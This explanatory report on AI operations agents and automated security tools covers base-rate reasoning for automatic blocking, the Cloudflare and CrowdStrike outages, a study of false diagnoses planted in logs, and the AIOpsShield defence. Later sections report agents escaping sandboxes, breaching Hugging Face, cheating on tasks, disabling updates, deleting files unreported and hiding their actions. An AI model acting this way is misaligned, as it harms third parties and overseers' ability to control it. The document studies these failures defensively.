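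Permissions that have been safe for years in an engineer's hands may be unsafe for an agent that inherits them. Many companies have tolerated broad permissions because the engineers who held them rarely did anything drastic. Abdelwahab points out that a person knows production and staging mean different things even where an API treats them alike, but an agent often does not make that distinction.

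Companies may also be loosening permissions so that agents can work unimpeded. Information Age reports that in a survey of 2,000 decision-makers by Delinea, another seller of access-control software, 90% of organisations were pressing IT staff to relax security controls for this purpose. If that is even roughly right, some access-control failures are a result of adopting AI.

Poor access control explains the Meta incident and the retail outage less well. In both, as in the earlier example of the engineer on call, the AI gave advice and an authorized person acted on it. Restricting the agent's access to data or servers would have made no difference. Limiting what the employee could change alone might have helped, as might requiring someone to check AI advice before it is used on a live system.

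### What the cases cannot show

We can't tell from these reports how often agents fail, because nobody has published how many times they ran without trouble. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. The failure rate would be about 0.2% if those came from 100,000 comparable tasks, and a thousand times lower if they came from 100 million. Larger counts have the same problem. The newsletter AI Eng Simplified cites 698 cases that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, logged between October 2025 and March 2026. That is nearly four a day, but the count includes any covert, deceptive or unrequested action by an AI system, harmful or not.

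There is no good comparison with ordinary failures either. In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, Mark Haranas (2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, so agents were evidently not the leading cause of the largest outages. This is little evidence about smaller outages like Cost Explorer's, which are too small for such a list.

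Dramatic failures are also much more likely to become public. Reporters want stories like that of a founder who lost a database in nine seconds and received a written confession from the agent. When an agent wrongly closes a security alert or adds an unnecessary network route, the mistake may go unnoticed. Cases where an approval gate or a failed permission check stopped an agent in time rarely make the news, although they would be the best evidence that such safeguards work. Most of the cases here also involve coding agents or general assistants, and none involves a firewall or an endpoint product, so they are only indirect evidence about security tools with similar privileges.

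People also sometimes blame AI for failures it did not cause. In November 2026, more than 450 million Microsoft 365 users lost email, and other organisations had outages over the following days. According to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, social media users blamed cyberattacks and rogue AI, but most of the outages came from system upgrades that went wrong. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports that Microsoft described its own outage as a technical problem, not an AI-agent incident. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because Entrepreneur links the failures to the many software fixes that followed AI's discovery of so many flaws. That possible indirect role makes the outages hard to classify in a simple count of AI incidents.

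Nearly everyone who has described these events has something to gain or lose. Amazon sells Kiro to its own cloud customers. Crane had angry clients and had contacted lawyers. Railway's account of the deletion also promotes Railway's own agent, and Cyera sells software for controlling agents. The Financial Times' sources were anonymous, so readers cannot judge their motives. The most reliable details are those that someone admitted against their own interest or that opposing sides both reported. For example, Railway admitted that its API deleted volumes immediately with no way to undo it, and opposing sides both reported the excessive permissions at AWS.

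## When should a security product block or isolate on its own?

An endpoint product that isolates a laptop by mistake stops one person from working. But if the laptop has ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, waiting for an analyst could let it spread and stop the whole company from working. The operator therefore needs to know how likely an alarm is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do.

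### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's security software examines 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and file openings, and 10 of them belong to an attack. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms. But 0.1% of 999,990 harmless events is about 1,000 false alarms, so the probability that any given alarm is real is

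9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%.

People tend to expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson applied it to security software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The calculation is an instance of Bayes' theorem:

P(attack given alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm given attack) / P(alarm)

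Here P(alarm) counts true and false alarms together, and with so few attacks, nearly all of it comes from the false ones.

Axelsson's example is a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that never misses an intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, about 58% of its alarms would still be real. The false-positive rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. In the first example, cutting false positives tenfold would raise the share of real alarms from 1% to 9%, while catching every malicious event would barely change it.

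Axelsson expected that staff who faced mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people lose faith in a warning device well before half its alarms are false.

Requiring more evidence can improve the odds that an alarm is real. If a second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will flag the same harmless event about once a day, and roughly 91% of their joint alarms will be real. In practice, detectors are rarely that independent. A btw.media analysis of the security company Darktrace lists harmless events that look abnormal, such as a new payroll export or the migration of a company's user directory. A migration could easily set off both detectors.

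Another way is to monitor machines that have few routine events. In *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, Fenigshtein (2025) of Microsoft argues that alarms on domain controllers, the servers that check logins across a Windows network, are more likely to be real because these servers have fewer routine events than laptops. With 100,000 events instead of 1,000,000 and the same 10 attacks, about 9% of the first detector's alarms would be real.

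### How sure does the product need to be?

Even a 1% chance of an attack can justify acting if the action is cheap enough. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C_false the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_missed the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, since it does needless damage whenever the alarm is false. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is cheaper when

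p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

This rule assumes that acting averts the whole loss. The costs below are invented to show how much the threshold can vary.

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost of a missed attack | Threshold | Act on a 1% alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% | Yes |
| Isolate a domain controller | $200,000 | $500,000 | 29% | No |
| Block a few ports on a domain controller | $2,000 | $500,000 | 0.4% | Yes |

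The same alarm justifies isolating the laptop but not the domain controller, although an attack on the controller would cause ten times the loss. Isolating the controller would lock out everyone who needs to log in, so a much higher probability of attack is needed to justify it. A milder action lowers that threshold, provided that it stops the attack. If isolation averted only half the loss, the threshold would rise to 0.8% for the laptop and 44% for the controller.

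The rule also treats waiting as doing nothing, but an analyst may look at the alarm a few minutes later. Suppose a ten-minute check of the laptop would allow only $5,000 of extra damage. The threshold for acting immediately then rises to about 4%, so the 1% alarm should go to the analyst. But checking all 1,010 alarms would take 168 hours a day, or the full working day of 21 people. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies for how long to wait before responding when acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless.

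Finally, the rule applies to each alarm separately. If a company with 1,000 laptops had them all wrongly isolated in one day, the cost could be far more than $200 per laptop, because nobody would be left working.

### What Microsoft's product does

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption isolates devices and suspends accounts on its own. Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of at least 99% for these actions, measured on production data. This figure is precision, the share of alarms that are real, which was 1% in the example above. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually.

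Under the cost rule, a 99% threshold would be right only if a wrongful isolation cost 99 times as much as a missed attack, which is implausible for most laptops. But Microsoft doesn't know each customer's costs, and analysts can still review alarms below the threshold. A vendor also has more to lose from a mistake that customers can see than from an attack that its product left to the analysts.

The 99% precision figure does not guarantee the same result on a customer's own network. An independent analysis, trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), describes it as a design target for the detectors and notes that Microsoft has not published false-positive rates across its customers. Precision also does not measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

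Microsoft's main example of speed comes from QNET, a direct-selling company. According to Microsoft, Defender isolated a compromised computer there 128 seconds after the first alert. It took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose an action, and 26 seconds to carry it out. The attacker's code was already running when the first alert fired, but Microsoft observed no further malicious activity after the isolation. Microsoft selected this case, and nobody can know how far the attack would have gone if an analyst had taken ten minutes to isolate the computer.

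Microsoft has always treated important servers differently. In an earlier interview in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, Microsoft's Tamir said that wrongly isolating machines would significantly disrupt a customer's operations, and key systems were then off limits to automatic disruption. Defender can now act on them, but according to trackr.live, full automatic isolation applies only to employees' workstations. On domain controllers and the servers that assign or look up network addresses, Defender blocks particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves essential functions running. The last row of the table follows the same reasoning. Fenigshtein reports that taking an asset's importance into account let Defender stop attacks several days earlier in 40% of triggered incidents, but that is Microsoft's own figure and doesn't include a count of mistakes.

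Customers can exempt user accounts, groups of devices and IP addresses from Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because exempt machines lose the feature's protection. Exempting a group of devices also affects Defender's automated investigations of them. Customers have to open a support case to turn the whole feature off.

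According to Microsoft's configuration guide, Defender's attack disruption acts without approval even at the "semi" automation levels, where some or all repairs to a device need approval. An administrator who wants to exempt a group from attack disruption has to choose "no automated response".

Staff can reverse an action by selecting it in Defender's Action center and pressing Undo, and automatic isolation ends by itself after a set time. This reduces the harm from mistakes, but some actions may be hard to reverse, and others could be reversed by accident. According to trackr.live, a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company's VPN (an encrypted link to the office network) cannot reach Defender's cloud service once isolated, so staff may be unable to release it remotely. Microsoft warns that a customer's script that keeps every current employee's account enabled could reactivate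 an account that Defender suspended during an attack.

Automated containment actions that are each justified can together disrupt a business. For *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Enriquez (2026) tested this risk by simulating an attack on a small laboratory network with 18 accounts. Defender disabled all of them, including the local domain administrator's, and left the domain inaccessible, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Undoing such actions requires someone with the right permissions who can still sign in.

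The network was tiny and Enriquez set out to trigger the response, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in a real company. But it does show that a high threshold for each action doesn't limit the actions' combined effect. Enriquez calls for system-wide limits and for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges. For example, an operator could require that one administrator account always stay active, or cap how many accounts the product may suspend in an hour.

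Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025, in which an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices within minutes. The containment worked, but the analysts didn't realise that Defender was responsible. They mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in senior security staff. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper and told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on and make targeted exceptions.

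### Darktrace's graded responses

Darktrace's software learns how each device in an organisation normally behaves and responds when a device behaves differently. Its responses vary in severity, which limits the disruption from a false alarm. According to Darktrace, the mildest response blocks only connections that match the suspicious one, such as outgoing file transfers on a single port. A stronger response restricts the device to its normal behaviour, or to what is normal for similar devices, so an employee can probably continue routine work. The most severe response cuts the device off completely.

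Customers can limit these responses to certain hours, devices or events. In factories and other industrial sites, where stopping a machine may be dangerous or expensive, they can choose automatic or human-approved responses for each device or part of the network. Many customers begin in "human confirmation" mode, where a person approves each action, and Darktrace reports that they switch to full autonomy within weeks.

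Waiting for that confirmation can also let an attack continue. In an older case described by Darktrace, the product recommended blocking a suspicious download but was in human confirmation mode. The download went ahead, and the infected device then contacted the attacker's server again. Darktrace presents this as an argument for autonomy, but a full argument would also have to include cases where a person rejected a bad recommendation, which a vendor has little reason to publish.

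The same gap affects most of the industry's numbers. btw.media cites Darktrace's claim that responses at Vulcan Steel took 30.5 seconds on average, and notes that such customer stories don't show how many decisions staff reversed. Security MEA's *Sophos’ Agentic SOC Compresses Threat Response to 89 Seconds* relays similar figures from Sophos, another security vendor, whose AI closed 52% of the cases in its managed service without a person. Without a count of wrongly closed cases, readers can't tell from that figure how well the AI did the work. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as correct detections.

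Most security teams still keep a person involved. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of security professionals, 14% said AI in their operations centre could take some remediation actions independently, 70% said it needed human approval, and 13% said it could only make recommendations. Security chiefs reported independent action more often (18%) than threat analysts (9%), who are probably closer to the daily work.

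Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a higher figure from a survey by Kai, another vendor, in which 32% of organisations allowed automated remediation without approval. Kai asked about the handling of software vulnerabilities, where an automatic action may be a routine update, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

### When the product itself breaks

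A product that sits in the path of traffic can also block everyone by crashing. On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot detection made a large number of websites unreachable (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare relays traffic between visitors and its customers' websites through servers called proxies. A machine-learning model on these proxies scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the features, or inputs, that the model should use. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots.

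At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the access permissions on the database that produced the file. The query that collected the features did not specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it also returned duplicates from a second part. The model normally used about 60 features, and the proxy software had reserved memory for at most 200, which the new file exceeded. Cloudflare's newer proxy software had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

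Neither a model error nor an attack caused the failure, but Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack at first. Only some of the database servers had received the change, so the system sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, also went down by coincidence. Engineers restored an earlier file at 14:30, and all services were working again by 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, recorded the failures from about 11:30 and found that they came from servers, not network connections.

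A security control fails open if traffic passes unchecked when the control breaks, and fails closed if traffic stops. Cloudflare's newer proxies failed closed, though nobody had chosen that for bot detection. The older proxies kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Because a zero counted as strong evidence of a bot, customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. A control can fail open reliably only if the rules that depend on it can distinguish a missing score from a bad one.

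The cost rule also applies to this choice. When a detector stops working, the best remaining estimate of p is the base rate, which was 10 in 1,000,000 in the earlier example. Failing closed is then better only if letting in one malicious request does about 100,000 times as much harm as turning away a legitimate one. The ratio is far lower for a shop that uses bot detection to stop rivals from copying its prices, so the shop should fail open. The base rate could rise, though, if attackers noticed that the detector was down.

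A login check is different, because one intruder may be able to steal everything behind it. Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identities before they reach a company's internal applications, failed closed during the outage. Most users could not log in, but according to Cloudflare, nobody whose login failed reached an application. Failing closed was probably right, although it kept employees from their work.

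Cloudflare says that when its systems receive a file they cannot read, they now go back to the last version that worked, which it calls "fail stale". A slightly old file may miss some new bots, but that is much better than having no detector or no website. If no old version is available, the system fails open or closed depending on the product, and Cloudflare chose open for bot detection.

### Releasing detection data in stages

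The outage would have been much smaller if Cloudflare had first sent the file to a few machines. The security industry had already seen the danger of skipping this step. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which makes endpoint protection, crashed Windows computers around the world, including some at hospitals and airlines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

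CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained patterns for recognising attackers' behaviour, which CrowdStrike keeps separate from its AI models. No language model was involved. The new patterns required 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read beyond the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test patterns accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it.

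CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both treated data they had produced themselves as safe and sent it out widely before they knew whether it worked. Recovery was harder for CrowdStrike's customers because many of their computers restarted and crashed repeatedly. Cloudflare could replace the bad file on its own servers within hours, while CrowdStrike needed ten days to get about 99% of its Windows installations back online.

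CrowdStrike now sends each update to a small test group, then to progressively larger groups, pausing between groups to look for crashes or a jump in false alarms. Cloudflare has built a similar system for configuration and model data, which monitors each stage and reverses a bad change automatically. Cloudflare estimates that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. However, Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that a change it was making as part of this safety work caused an outage on 20 February 2026.

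Staged release also delays protection. Cloudflare had been sending out its feature file every few minutes because bots change tactics quickly, and each hour of testing leaves customers still waiting for the update exposed to new attacks for another hour. The best delay depends on the machine. CrowdStrike now lets customers decide where and when updates arrive, so a hospital could take new patterns immediately on office laptops and delay them for a day on the servers that run its wards.

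## What can turn a component against the system it manages?

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike disrupted their customers with data they had produced themselves and trusted too readily. An operations agent's input is less reliable because people outside the organisation write some of it. Even when everything it reads is true, an agent can do damage by taking a shortcut to its goal that its operator would not have accepted.

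### Why strangers write part of the logs

To help engineers see what went wrong, applications usually copy the input that caused an error into their logs. If someone tries to log in under a name that doesn't exist, the log may include that name. A stranger can therefore put text into a company's logs by causing an error, and an agent investigating a fault reads those error messages first.

Outsiders can influence other inputs too. Customers write support tickets, and an alert about a suspicious email may quote a subject line that a criminal wrote. Metrics contain only numbers, but a visitor can cause enough errors to set off an alert and start the agent.

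An engineer would be suspicious of a username that contained advice on repairing the server. A language model receives the username and the application's own message as one stretch of text, and it may give both the same weight. Attackers forged log entries to hide their activity long before there were AI agents. One conventional defence, checking that each entry has the right format, doesn't help here because a correctly formatted entry can still contain a false explanation.

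An agent that acts on such text becomes a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing its privileges. A visitor who can't change the server can then do so through the agent.

### False diagnoses in the telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues tested how easily planted text can mislead an operations agent. They used three simulated applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site), none of which had a real fault. The attacker had only a visitor's access and didn't know which model or agent the site used. The planted text gave a plausible but false explanation for some errors and suggested a repair that would make the system less secure.

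Each attack aimed to cause one of three harmful repairs: adding a software source that the attacker controls, downgrading to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting. The downgrade resembles the bad MongoDB advice described earlier, except that here an attacker wants it.

The researchers combined these with two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The simpler design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash adds supervision of the workflow and can draw on past failures. They ran each of the 36 combinations (3 × 3 × 2 × 2) five times, and the agent submitted the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials.

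| What varied | Share of trials in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel site 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade 93%, untrusted software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The differences between applications came mostly from what a visitor could write. On the hotel site, visitors could influence only the web addresses in the traces, and the standard encoding of those addresses garbled the planted text. The shop produced far more telemetry that visitors couldn't influence, so the agent sometimes finished without reading a false entry. GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to notice that the entries made no sense in context, but about 82% of the attacks still succeeded against GPT-4.1 with the Flash design.

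Generic prompt injections, which try to replace a model's task with a new one, all failed when the researchers ran ten standard phrasings three times each. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures, and in most of the rest it ignored the text. The comparison covered only the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct, but that was the easiest combination for the attacker, and the researchers had switched off the model's external filters.

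The difference probably arises because developers train models to resist text that gives them a new task, while a false diagnosis offers a quick way to complete the task they already have. Prompt injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta also consistently missed the false diagnoses.

The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing. In one run, the planted text blamed the web server for the errors, and the agent looked up the server's exact software version and added it to its report. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the report, especially since an outsider would not normally know the version.

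Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether each submitted repair matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. A trial counted as a success as soon as the agent submitted the harmful repair, so the 90% may include repairs that an engineer or a conventional check would have stopped.

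### Removing the strangers' text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes visitors' text before the agent can read it. During setup, it sends a unique marker string through every public input it can find, then searches the telemetry for that string to identify where outsiders can write. For each log format where the marker appears, a language model drafts a template that separates the application's text from the visitor's. The researchers advise operators to check these templates by hand because the model may get them wrong.

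Once the agent is running, the software replaces the text a visitor supplied in each log entry with a neutral label. For example, a username might become "User#12". The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one account caused 500 failed logins. Engineers keep the original logs.

This kind of filtering suits operations work unusually well. An application produces a limited set of log formats, which its owner can list in advance, and most are regular enough for ordinary software to parse. An agent also seldom needs a visitor's exact words to repair a server. By contrast, a chatbot that answers questions about web pages needs the text of those pages.

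When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before. But this test reused the original attacks, so it doesn't show whether the defence would stop an attacker who knew about it and searched for a gap. The researchers argue that defenders have the advantage in such a search because they can read the application's source code, which attackers usually can't.

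Setup can still miss an input, and some software writes log messages with no regular structure. A new release may add messages, so operators would have to repeat the setup as the application changes. The defence also covers only text that arrives through the application, so it does nothing about a malicious tool that someone has added to the agent, for example.

Support tickets are harder to protect because removing the customer's description would leave little to investigate. Security operations centres have a similar problem, since the attacker's text is often the evidence. An agent can't judge whether an email is fraudulent if a filter has replaced the email with "Message 7". Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on the AI used in these centres, which reads much the same kinds of logs, but they left testing it to future research.

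### Are current models harder to fool?

The model versions in these experiments date from August 2024 and April 2025, and GPT-4.1's better result suggests that later models would resist more often. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI model tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes newer models. In one of its benchmarks, prompt injections against agents succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

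Even 2.3% could be too high for a component that reads text from the public. Suppose that every set of 15 attacks has a 2.3% chance of success, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 450 attempts, or 30 sets, then succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.023)^30 ≈ 50%.

450 requests is very few for a public website. The real probability is likely lower, because a model that resists one phrasing tends to resist similar ones.

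A model that scores well on this benchmark may still accept false diagnoses. GPT-4o resisted every generic injection that Pasquini and colleagues tried, but accepted the false diagnosis in 96% of its trials. The low scores for the newest Gemini models are encouraging, but an operator would want those models tested on misleading telemetry as well.

Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. That appeals to organisations that want to keep their logs in-house. According to iAfrica, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says a company that hosts such a model itself needs to know what protection comes by default.

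### The agent that turned off the updates

In specification gaming, an AI system meets its goal as written but not as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly without ever finishing the race. When a model learns such a trick because training rewards it, researchers usually call this reward hacking.

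Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep a service available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Security updates need a five-minute restart every week, or 260 minutes a year. The agent can't reach its target while the updates continue, so it turns them off.

An agent with an availability target can reach 100% by putting off updates. The dashboard shows no problem until someone exploits a flaw that an update would have closed. The agent stays within its permissions, because scheduling maintenance is part of its job, and its information is accurate, because the updates do cause downtime. An engineer with the same target would probably complain that it was impossible to meet.

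A more careful instruction covers only the shortcuts its author thought of. If the operator forbids turning updates off, the agent could postpone each update by another week. If the operator forbids that too, it could change the monitoring so that restarts no longer count as downtime. The agent at PocketOS, which used a token from an unrelated file to get past a login problem, also put finishing its task ahead of limits a person would have understood.

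### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, including one for internal research only, which was behind most of what followed. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access, and with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models were capable of.

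The sandboxes could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. Agents found flaws in this service and used it to get online and to leave messages for other agents that were supposed to be working alone. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

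Some agents then looked for answers on other companies' systems. Starting on 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on dozens of its servers over the following days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own agents were responsible. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

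Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI attributes the intrusion largely to agents trying to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so the agents causing the trouble were mostly ones that had no legitimate way to finish.

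Most agents had already obtained the right string by cheating. They kept hacking because some had read in public material about ExploitGym that an answer counts only if the agent found it through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this, so the extra days of hacking didn't raise their scores.

Messages between agents had much the same effect as planted text in a log. One agent paused because running its code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted a go-ahead on the agents' message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although no agent had the right to give it. Other agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and refused to join in.

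OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents from breaching Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. The company has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

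Most of these details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people understand the event. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research also investigated it, working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions.

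An infrastructure agent works under different conditions from OpenAI's models, which had been asked to break into software. Attacking someone else's server was therefore a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent that restarts web services. The weaker safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. But OpenAI measured this on ExploitGym, so the reduction may differ for an operations agent with other software and broader access.

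Impossible tasks are common in operations. An agent may be asked to restore a service when the fault lies in another company's network, or to clear an alert that comes from a broken sensor. OpenAI now rewards models in training for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An operator can similarly accept "I could not fix this" as a valid result.

A smaller incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also involved an impossible task. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff had misconfigured a hacking test, and as a result no model could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. OpenAI describes a separate case in which a configuration mistake at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's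 models, let the models reach the public internet.

### How often do models cheat?

AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that falls outside a task's scope or rules. All five models it examined in hacking tests tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI regards its figures as minimums because the AI monitor that searched the records may have missed some attempts.

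When asked about their conduct, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's own report of how it repaired something.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs with cheating ranges across 20 models from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario that closely resembles operations work, an agent had to free up space in a build cache where several teams keep files they need to assemble software. According to Faisal, the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

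These rates are imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The same model scored 11% on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the best result on CheatBench, but four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test. Small differences are therefore weak grounds for choosing a model, though a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8% is hard to dismiss. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

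To predict what happens in production, an operator would also need to know how often real work offers a harmful shortcut. The expected number per day is

tasks per day × share of tasks that offer a harmful shortcut × cheating rate.

Suppose an agent carries out 500 tasks a day and 2% of them offer such a shortcut. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, the agent would take one about every 12 days. At 62.8%, it would take about six a day. The 2% is invented, and both frequencies are proportional to it. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, believes that such opportunities arise many times a day in ordinary work and therefore wants a rate very close to zero.

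The cheating rate may also differ in production. It could be lower, since Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. It could be higher on long, difficult jobs, because the agents behind the Hugging Face incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning. Mazeika warns that training may accidentally teach models to evade their monitors. If so, a measured rate could be low partly because models hide their cheating better.

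The behaviour has also occurred outside tests. In May 2026, METR published a study of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by hiding what they had done.

A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 complaints that users posted publicly. About 17% involve destructive actions and 7% unauthorised access, though nearly four in five describe little or no lasting damage. Nobody has verified these complaints, and a language model sorted them into categories.

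### What a boundary has to withstand

Defences against deception do little to prevent shortcuts. AIOpsShield would not have stopped the agent that turned off the updates, because everything that agent read was true. A model that has learned to give up on impossible tasks can still be deceived by a log entry that makes the task look easy. Better models and cleaner inputs make both kinds of failure rarer, but a permission boundary has to hold whether the model has been deceived or is taking a shortcut to finish its task.

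In the uptime example, the operator could deny the agent permission to change update settings. That would work whether the agent was trying to raise the availability figure or had been misled by a planted log entry linking the updates to an outage.

A deceived agent can do harm with the rights its job requires. The agents in the telemetry experiments needed no extra access, since installing and reconfiguring software is an ordinary part of repairing a server. An operator can't remove those rights without making the agent useless, but can restrict them, for example to software versions the organisation has approved.

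A persistent agent may also find access that its operator has overlooked. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a service that the sandboxes needed. Operators should assume that an agent may eventually try every credential it can read and every service it can contact. OpenAI has since added network controls meant to keep a single compromised workload or supporting service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks.

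Approvals need the same protection. The agent that paused at Hugging Face continued because another agent was able to write a convincing approval where the first agent would look. A planted log entry or forged ticket could have the same effect on an operations agent, so software outside the model has to verify who gave an approval before the action can run.

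## How is a permission boundary built?

A permission boundary depends on authorisation, the decision about whether a given principal may take a given action on a given resource. Software outside the model has to make that decision.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

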